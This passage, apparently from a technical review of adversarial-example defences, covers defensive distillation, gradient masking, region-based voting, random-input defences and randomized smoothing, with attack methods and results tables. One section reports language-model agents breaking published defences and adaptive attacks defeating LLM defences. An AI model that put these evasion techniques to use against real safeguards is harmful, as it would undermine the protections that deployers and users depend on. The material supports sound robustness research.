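|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
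| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. At T = 1, the network trains on soft labels but the temperature never changes. The attack worked about as well there as it did without distillation, so the extra information in the labels can't have stopped it at higher temperatures.

Two other measurements seemed to confirm that the network had become smoother. On CIFAR-10 without distillation, the average gradient was larger than 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 test images. With distillation at T = 100, it was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of them. The paper describes this as a reduction by factors of up to 10³⁰. On MNIST, the attack had to change an average of 1.55% of pixels (about 12) to reach the easiest wrong label before distillation, and 14.08% (about 110) after it. The attack gave up at 112 pixels, so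 the higher average probably reflects mostly failed searches.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might do better, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race because it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* added a test with the gradient-sign attack. At noise of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

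### Why the gradients vanish

Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the change of temperature in step 4. During training, the logits are divided by 100 before they enter the softmax. The network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual so that its answers are still confident. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At test time, these large logits enter the softmax without being divided.

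Suppose a network has two labels and, for some image, the correct label's logit is 5 higher than the other's after both are divided by T = 100. If g is the lead, the probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and the derivative of p with respect to g is p(1 − p).

- **At T = 100:** g is 5, p is 0.9933 and the rate is 0.0067, which is small but usable.
- **At T = 1:** g is 500, and the rate is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸.

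Neural networks commonly use 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the second rate as exactly zero. (64-bit arithmetic can represent e⁻⁵⁰⁰, but it also rounds to zero once the lead exceeds about 745.) The gradient for each pixel is this rate multiplied by the pixel's effect on g, so every gradient is zero and the gradient-sign attack returns the image unchanged. Papernot and colleagues also used 32-bit arithmetic, and their gradients of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ were close to the smallest values it can represent.

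Lowering the temperature after training doesn't change which label the network picks. The network picks the label with the largest logit, and dividing all the logits by 100 keeps them in the same order. Noise that reduces the top label's lead from 5 to 0 at T = 100 also reduces it from 500 to 0 at T = 1, so lowering the temperature can't move any adversarial example further from the image.

### Repairing the attack

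An attacker can recover usable gradients by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, computed gradients from softmax(Z(x)/T) and used them to craft noise for the network that runs at T = 1. They also simplified the saliency-map attack. Their version chooses one pixel at a time by the difference α − β, where α is the pixel's effect on the target label and β is its effect on all other labels. The original attack chooses pairs of pixels by the product −α·β.

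They made these changes because the original saliency-map attack uses the gradients of the logits, which don't vanish, but treats all changes in the logits as equally important. It may reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel raises a very unlikely label's logit from −100 to −90, even though the label's probability stays practically zero. Carlini and Wagner argue that the larger logits of a distilled network make this worse. Gradients of the probabilities give such changes almost no weight.

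Against a network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, which the paper gives as 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% and changed 45 pixels. The distilled network was, if anything, easier to fool, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distillation.

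Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resists the one-step gradient-sign attack after the logits are rescaled, and they don't know why. This resistance doesn't help against an attacker who takes more than one step.

### How much more noise it takes

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested distilled networks with their smallest-noise attacks, which compare logits directly and so avoid the softmax. These attacks succeeded on every image, under all three measures of noise. The average noise needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label was:

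| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Reaching the easiest wrong label on MNIST took 8.5 changed pixels without distillation and 10 with it. Papernot and colleagues had reported a rise from about 12 to 110 because they measured the least noise that one attack could find. Any attack gives only an upper limit on the noise needed, and a poor attack can put that limit far too high.

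Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the L2 and L-infinity noise needed for an attack by nearly 80%. But the L-infinity noise needed was still only 0.023, or about 6 brightness steps out of 255, which is within the usual budget of 8. The distillation temperature also made no difference to the noise needed. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, its correlation with the average L2 noise was −0.05.

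Defensive distillation mostly makes adversarial examples harder to find, whereas adversarial training moves many of them further from the original input. A better attack can therefore defeat distillation with little extra noise.

Hidden gradients don't stop a protector, who computes the noise on a substitute model anyway. The noise only has to be somewhat larger to transfer reliably to a distilled network, as Carlini and Wagner found in their transfer test.

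### The 2017 version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence. They attributed this to adversarial examples transferring from undefended networks and to the loss of useful gradients, and redesigned the method to address both.

The new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra label for outliers. The teacher classifies each training image 20 times, with some of its neurons randomly switched off each time, and the variance of its logits serves as a measure of uncertainty. The soft label then splits the probability between the correct answer and the outlier label:

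- probability of the outlier label = 0.9 × (variance for this image ÷ largest variance in the training set)
- probability of the correct label = 1 − probability of the outlier label

An image with half the largest variance gets 0.55 for its correct label and 0.45 for "outlier". The new network is meant to label unfamiliar inputs, including adversarial ones, as outliers. An extra term in the loss targets very small noise.

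The defended network classified 97.28% of clean MNIST images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the undefended network. The defence correctly classified or flagged a large share of gradient-sign and saliency-map examples with an L2 size below 4. It was less effective against an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, which could still evade it at certain confidence settings. Noise crafted on other networks did about as much damage as noise crafted on the defended network, which suggests that the new version of the defence didn't rely on hidden gradients.

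Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and it covered only MNIST. The extension didn't displace adversarial training.

### Gradient masking in other defences

Distillation turned out to be one case of gradient masking, the problem that also affects one-step adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term for any defence that lacks useful gradients for crafting adversarial examples, and call the gradients obfuscated when the design of the defence makes this unavoidable. They describe three ways it happens, and an attack for each:

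- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful slope or is numerically unstable. A defence might round each pixel to a few brightness levels before classifying the image, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker applies the rounding when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.
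- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence randomises the input or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often arise when a defence runs a long loop to clean up the input before classifying it. The attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were meant to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, all within the noise limits set in the original papers. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the defences also used. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues showed no sign of obfuscated gradients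 and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the noise still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger noise budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

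The networks trained with the one-step method described earlier clearly show the last sign, since they did better under gradient-sign noise of 5/255 than under noise of 3/255. But a defence can pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, make this point about defences that inject random noise into the network, and criticise researchers for treating the tests as conclusive.

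Gradient masking can also happen by accident. To run networks on phones and other small devices, engineers often round the weights and signals to a few values. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy rounding makes gradients vanish or become erratic, so the network looks robust to simple attacks. An attacker can craft the noise on a full-precision copy and then use it against the rounded network.

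Even strong standard tests can miss some adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a subtler form of masking, in which one part of the attacker's loss dominates the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction. An attack that handles the parts of the loss separately outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. AutoAttack's robust accuracies are therefore also upper limits, though probably much tighter than those from the early tests of distillation.

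### Automated attacks on published defences

Breaking a defence used to require an expert to read the code, find out what was blocking the gradients and write an attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and test whether language models can break defences too. Their benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a standard noise budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

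Their agent, a language model that can run code and revise its work, goes through four stages. The best early model on real research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Obtain gradients from it | 22 |
| Make a one-step gradient-sign attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

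Many of the failures came from obstacles that human attackers had also faced. Some defences contained steps with no gradient, and the model couldn't find a smooth replacement. In one case it summed the input pixels to produce a gradient, which was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the model never found the right fix. Old software was also an obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library.

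In the final version, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the simplified defences, so much of the remaining difficulty came from untidy research code. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably do considerably better. Even in the first version, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

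Defences for language models have had the same trouble. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences with attacks adapted to each. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new attack algorithms that succeeded every time against a hardened model. The best earlier automated attack had succeeded 82% of the time against that model. The paper argues that any new defence should withstand this kind of automated search before anyone trusts it.

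## Region-based classification and the extra noise it demands

Unlike distillation, which retrains the network, region-based classification runs an ordinary trained network on many randomly altered copies of each input and takes a vote. Cao and Gong (2017) proposed it in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* as a way to resist adversarial examples without losing accuracy on clean inputs. The vote corrects almost all targeted examples made with the least possible noise, but twice that much noise is usually enough to defeat it.

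### Voting over a cube

The idea came from a measurement on a single handwritten 0 from MNIST. Cao and Gong used Carlini and Wagner's three smallest-noise attacks to turn it into each of the other nine digits, which gave 27 adversarial examples. Around each one they drew 10,000 random points, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. For most of the adversarial examples, the network correctly labelled a majority of these points as 0. It also correctly labelled almost all of the points drawn around the original image.

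The classifier applies the same procedure to every input x:

1. Draw m random points from a cube centred on x, in which no entry differs from x by more than r and every entry stays between 0 and 1.
2. Run the ordinary network on each point.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Ideally, the classifier would return the label that fills the largest share of the cube, but the regions are too irregular to measure exactly, so the vote estimates that label. Cao and Gong set m to 1,000, so classifying one image takes a thousand runs of the network.

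They explain the result by noting that an attack that minimises noise stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two classes, so the adversarial example lies just inside the wrong region. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if the boundary were flat, random noise would push the point back across it less than half the time, and the vote would still be wrong. The wrong region must also be narrow there, so that most directions lead out of it.

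He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured how far they could move from each MNIST image before the label changed, using 784 random directions and their opposites. From an adversarial example made with as little noise as possible, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class.

### Choosing the size of the cube

If r is too small, the cube around an adversarial example barely overlaps the correct region. If r is too large, the cube around a clean image includes parts of other classes' regions, and the vote misclassifies the image.

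Cao and Gong choose r using 5,000 clean images held out of training. Starting at zero, they raise r in steps of 0.01 as long as voting remains at least as accurate as the network alone. They keep the largest such r because an adversarial example must then be further inside the wrong region for the vote to misclassify it. The search uses no adversarial examples, since the defender may not know which attack to expect.

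It gave 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is about 5 brightness steps out of 255, less than the usual noise budget of 8. Both values describe how far the defender's random noise reaches. They are not noise budgets in the earlier sense, and they are a poor guide to how much crafted noise the vote withstands.

### Four classifiers compared

Cao and Gong compared voting with an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one distilled at T = 100. Voting matched the ordinary network's clean accuracy, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 88.1% and distillation lowered it to 88.3%. (When He and colleagues tried voting on 100 CIFAR-10 images, it scored 93% against 96% for their ordinary network, so it may not always be free.)

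For the attacks, they took 100 images from each collection and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong labels. The table gives the success rate on MNIST, then on CIFAR-10:

| Targeted attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Distilled | Region voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-noise, L2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.2% / 2.6% |
| Smallest-noise, L-infinity | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.1% / 2.7% |
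| Smallest-noise, L0 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 19.1% / 6.3% |
| Repeated gradient-sign | 99.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.1% / 29% |
| One-step gradient-sign | 38% / 72% | 45% / 70% | 52% / 64% | 11% / 50% |
| Saliency-map | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 53% / 78% |

The comparison favours voting because only the other three classifiers faced noise made specifically for them. A vote count has no gradient, so Cao and Gong crafted the noise on the underlying network, stopped once it succeeded there, and then tried it on the vote. The smallest-noise attacks also have no fixed noise budget, so a success rate of 100% is weak evidence about a classifier's robustness, and the size of the noise is more informative.

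The adversarially trained network was also a weak competitor, so the table doesn't show that voting beats strong adversarial training. Cao and Gong called the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues the state of the art, but rejected it because it reduces accuracy on clean examples too much (on CIFAR-10 it had lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%). They instead used the older method of Goodfellow and colleagues, with adversarial examples from DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. On MNIST, the resulting network was easier to fool than the ordinary one. Fooling it took an average L2 noise of 1.41, compared with 2.01 for the ordinary network.

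Attacks that add more noise than necessary fool the region-based vote more often than efficient attacks do. On MNIST, the saliency-map attack changed 72 pixels on average to fool the ordinary network, and 53% of its examples also fooled the vote. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed only 19 pixels, and 19.1% of its examples also fooled the vote. Cao and Gong suggest that the extra noise moves an example further past the decision boundary.

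Voting is also a much weaker defence when the attacker will accept any wrong label. The test used nine adversarial examples per image, one for each wrong label, and an attack succeeded if at least one of them fooled the vote. The smallest-noise L2 attack succeeded on 19% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. The crudest attack, the one-step gradient-sign method, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. Its noise averaged 0.0079 per entry, or 2 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 0.0065 for the ordinary network.

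### More noise defeats the vote

An attacker who knows about the vote can move the example deeper into the wrong region, until most of the cube lies in that region. The simplest way is to raise k, the lead that Carlini and Wagner's attack requires for the target label. With k at about 20, every targeted MNIST example fooled the vote, and the noise was 70% larger on average than at k = 0. On CIFAR-10, complete success took twice as much noise as at k = 0. Its L2 length was roughly 0.4, still within the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for the same images.

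These figures apply one value of k to all images, which wastes noise on the easy ones. When Cao and Gong tried several values for each image and kept the successful example with the least noise, the attack again succeeded every time and the extra noise shrank. The table shows the average L2 noise:

| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Distilled | Region voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 2.01 | 1.41 | 1.95 | 2.65 |
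| MNIST, any wrong label | 1.35 | 0.93 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

For targeted attacks, voting raised the noise by 32% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase was only slightly larger than the increase from distillation.

Cao and Gong also tried stretching the noise. If d is the noise that fools the ordinary network, the stretched example is

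x″ = x + (1 + a) · d

with any entry outside the range from 0 to 1 pulled back to the limit. At a = 1 the noise is twice as long. The best result on MNIST was 64% success, at a = 1, using L2 noise. On CIFAR-10 it was 85%, at a = 1.8, using L-infinity noise. Half the examples already succeeded at a = 0.25 on MNIST and a = 0.75 on CIFAR-10.

Beyond the peak, more stretching lowers the success rate. The noise d points from the original image towards the target label's region, but stretching it too far carries the image through that region and into a third label's region. This counts as a failure in a targeted attack, though many of these cases would still count as successes in an untargeted one. Raising k avoids the problem because the attack searches again for each value of k and can change the noise's direction, whereas stretching keeps the direction fixed.

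Some of the large-noise digits no longer look like the originals. Cao and Gong point to a 2 altered towards 9 and a 4 altered towards 0, both at k = 20, and to a stretched 5 that people could hardly recognise as a 5. They argue that such cases aren't real successes, so the true success rates are lower than reported. But they don't say how many such cases there are, and all their examples are from MNIST. The argument is weaker for CIFAR-10, where even the best stretched attack changed entries by only about 5 brightness steps.

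Voting can lower accuracy when the adversarial noise is large enough. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a related defence that adds random noise inside the network and combines many runs. In its CIFAR-10 test, combining 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using one run under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong attacks. This can happen because voting makes the likelier answer even more likely to be chosen. With two labels, if each run is right 60% of the time, a majority of 51 runs is right about 93% of the time. If crafted noise cuts each run's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right about 7% of the time.

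### Attacks designed for random defences

Raising k is an indirect way to beat a vote, because it asks for confidence at one point and hopes that the surroundings follow. He and colleagues attack the surroundings directly. Their method, OptMargin, picks 19 random directions v₁ to v₁₉ of equal length, at right angles to one another, and adds v₂₀ = 0 for the image itself. It then minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀)

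where ℓᵢ is the correct label's lead over the next label at the point x′ + vᵢ, or zero if the network already gets that point wrong. The attack therefore looks for the smallest noise that fools the network at all 20 points together. Those points stand in for the whole cube, which is far cheaper than attacking every point in the vote.

They tested it on 100 images from each collection, with a vote of 100 samples and Cao and Gong's values of r. They also added voting to networks with the min-max training that Cao and Gong had left out. Noise is the root mean square per entry, out of 1 for MNIST and out of 255 for CIFAR-10:

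| Network and attack | MNIST noise | MNIST voting accuracy | CIFAR-10 noise | CIFAR-10 voting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest-noise | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| Ordinary, OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Adversarially trained, smallest-noise | 0.088 | 89% | 3.83 | 79% |
| Adversarially trained, OptMargin | 0.168 | 10% | 4.08 | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, OptMargin needed only 37% more noise than the smallest-noise attack to beat the vote almost completely. Adversarial training alone, without any voting, multiplied the smallest noise by more than four. On MNIST the order is reversed: voting roughly doubled the noise, and adversarial training raised it by a fifth. (The MNIST network had trained against L-infinity noise, which may partly explain its poor showing here.)

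The OptMargin examples still differ from clean images in their distances to the surrounding decision boundaries. He and colleagues trained a second classifier on these distances, and it distinguished the two kinds of image with 90.4% accuracy. The researchers leave open whether a better attack could also imitate the distances.

OptMargin keeps its 20 directions fixed throughout. The more general method, which Athalye and colleagues use against randomised defences, draws new ones at every step. They call it expectation over transformation, or EOT, and it rests on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

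∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

Here t is the defence's random change to the input and f is the network. At each step the attacker draws K random changes, computes the gradient under each, and uses the average to update the input. A single gradient mostly reflects one random draw, but averaging shrinks the random part in proportion to 1/√K, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth. What remains points towards noise that works under most draws. Each step takes K times as much computation as using a single draw.

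*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tried such attacks on three defences that randomly alter the input, and all three defences failed. It also found that more randomness made high-confidence examples harder for the attacker to produce, so random changes have some limited value. The next section covers voting with Gaussian noise, which offers stronger protection because it comes with a guarantee up to a certain noise size.

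### A 2024 defence and its re-evaluation

Random changes at test time remain attractive because they can make adversarial training unnecessary. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines them with a vote among the network's layers. Its classifier receives four copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. Separate outputs attached to the network's intermediate layers then each classify the image, because noise that changes the final layer's classification from dog to car often leaves the classification from earlier layers as dog.

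A rule called CrossMax combines these outputs. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest score across the layers, and takes a middle or high-ranked score for each label, such as the third highest, so one overconfident layer can't determine the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced images that looked like the target class, an effect previously seen in robust networks.

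Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and found severe gradient masking. CrossMax was a large part of the problem, so they crafted noise on a copy of the network that simply averaged the layers, and then used that noise on the real one. In this table, each attack from the fourth row down adds to the one above it:

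| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Noise crafted without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The test used only 100 images, but the fall is far too large to be chance. All the techniques were already known.

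The attackers also made a mistake in their first version, which reported accuracy near zero. It ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's noise from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the noise could reach 160/255. The figures above come from the corrected version. Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that uses all 54 layers, and showed that some successful attacks within 8/255 also misled people. Even so, the defence scored far below its original results and well below the best adversarially trained networks.

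### Random defences in 2026

Averaging has been just as damaging to newer defences that classify several random views of an image. *T-VSS* (2026) proposes such a defence for vision-language models, which process images and text together. When the attacker averaged gradients over the random views, every defence in its comparison fell below 8% robust accuracy on one standard network. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tried several ways of combining the views, and each gave nearly the same curve under this attack. It concludes that the weakness lies in the random views themselves, and limits its robustness claims to noise that attackers craft on another model.

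Attackers who see only a classifier's scores can also average them over repeated submissions of the same input. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), this approach succeeded almost 80% of the time against one randomised defence and 70% against two others. It succeeded less often against the paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the logits.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a network that replaces ordinary neurons with small rotating units, called oscillators, that pull their neighbours towards a common direction. The oscillators start in random positions. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images as usual. It classified 86.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws. It scored slightly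 higher than RobustBench's leader, which reached 75.3% under the standard version of AutoAttack, and took a small fraction of the computation to train.

The white-box figure is almost certainly too high. Noise that Habibi and colleagues crafted on an ordinary network, with no knowledge of the oscillators, did more damage than the white-box attack, cutting accuracy to 70.6%. Such black-box noise should be much weaker than a white-box attack, as it was against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The reversal is among the warning signs of masked gradients, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. Other checks showed no sign of masking, since more PGD steps did more damage and a gradient-free attack did less damage than the white-box one.

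Randomness doesn't seem to protect this network. A version with fixed starting positions and slightly different training settings scored 76.8%. This agrees with *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), which removed the randomness from several defences and found them no less robust. Fixed versions are also easier to test, because the attacker no longer has to average over random draws.

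In November, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, described a defence for vision-language models that makes one random change to each image and takes no vote, smoothing the image slightly and then shifting, rotating or rescaling it. They had noticed that moving an adversarial image by 3 pixels often restored the right answer, while moving it by 14 pixels did little. Their model divides images into patches 14 pixels wide, so the longer shift leaves every pixel in the same place within its patch, and adversarial noise apparently depends on that alignment.

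Their main tests used noise crafted on the undefended model, by an attacker unaware of the defence. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B was:

| Noise budget | Undefended | SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 45.8% |
| 4/255 | 10.9% | 42.4% |
| 16/255 | 4.1% | 34.3% |
| 32/255 | 2.2% | 24.2% |

The defence keeps half its accuracy at 32/255, which would be remarkable against an attacker who knew about it, but the tests at 16/255 and 32/255 included only attackers who did not. At smaller budgets, Chen and colleagues tested an attack that averages gradients over the defence's random changes. This attack partly got around the defence, and averaging over more draws generally made the attack stronger, though accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model.

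The unaware case still matters for privacy because the protector has to act first. The inference attacker can smooth or shift the data afterwards, so noise that works only at one exact alignment is a poor choice. The protector can average over likely changes when crafting the noise, but has to guess what those changes will be.

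## Randomized smoothing and the noise it can certify against

The random defences described so far were tested but not proven to work, so a better attack could still defeat them. Randomized smoothing also takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input, but it draws the random noise from a Gaussian distribution. This makes it possible to calculate a certified radius R and prove that no adversarial noise shorter than R changes the answer.

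### The first certificates

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) derived the first such guarantee from differential privacy, a method for publishing results from a database without exposing anyone's record. A differentially private calculation includes enough random noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A small change to the pixels can then move the classifier's average scores only by a limited amount, and the label stays the same if the top score's lead is too large for that movement to close. Earlier certified defences worked only on small networks, but this one could handle ImageNet.

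The bound was loose, meaning that the classifier always withstood more noise than the calculation showed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the tightest possible bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

### The certified radius

A smoothed classifier g starts from an ordinary classifier f, usually a network trained on noisy images. To classify x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry, runs f, and returns the label that f is most likely to give. Suppose f gives that label with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to x + d for all noise d with an L2 length below

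R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normal variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten. With σ = 0.5, the radius grows with p as follows:

| Probability of the top label | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size. It also holds no matter how the attacker crafts the noise, so neither white-box access nor gradient averaging can invalidate it.

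### Why the worst case is a half-space

The random copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and for any fixed noise d, the random copies of x + d form an identical cloud centred on x + d. We know only that f gives the top label to at least a share p of the cloud around x. In the proof, we use this to calculate the smallest share that label could have in the cloud around x + d.

Imagine designing f to make this share as small as possible. The top label must cover a share p of the first cloud, so it should go on the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of the densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of d. The worst possible f therefore gives the top label to everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to d, which is a half-space. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma,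 a statistical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

The rest takes place along a single line. A share p of the first cloud must lie behind the boundary, so the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by the length of d, written ‖d‖, leaves a share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ )

behind it. This is more than one half exactly when ‖d‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

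With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, noise of length 0.3 leaves the top label with at least 75% of the vote. Noise of length 0.64 could reduce that share to 50%, and noise of length 1 could reduce it to 24%. No proof that relies only on p can give a better guarantee, since f might be this half-space classifier, which fails just beyond R.

### Sampling limits the radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

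1. Run f on 100 random copies of x and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label comes up.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

If the label comes up 90,000 times, the lower limit is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.63. Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. The procedure can't certify a larger radius even for a classifier that gives every possible input the same label. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and reaching 5σ about 24 million.

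Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 of them at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Classifying an image without certifying it takes only 0.15 seconds, using a vote of 100 copies.

### The cost of more random noise

The radius is proportional to σ, but a larger σ also adds more random noise to the image, which makes it harder for f to classify. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the random noise has an L2 length of about 28, while the certified radius is at most 1.9.

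Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 in 2019 were:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
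| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. At σ = 0.25, for example, 3.81σ is 0.95, so the procedure can't certify any image at a radius of 1. Larger values of σ make larger radii possible but lower the accuracy at small ones. *CEAR* (2026) found the same trade-off in smoothed ensembles of networks.

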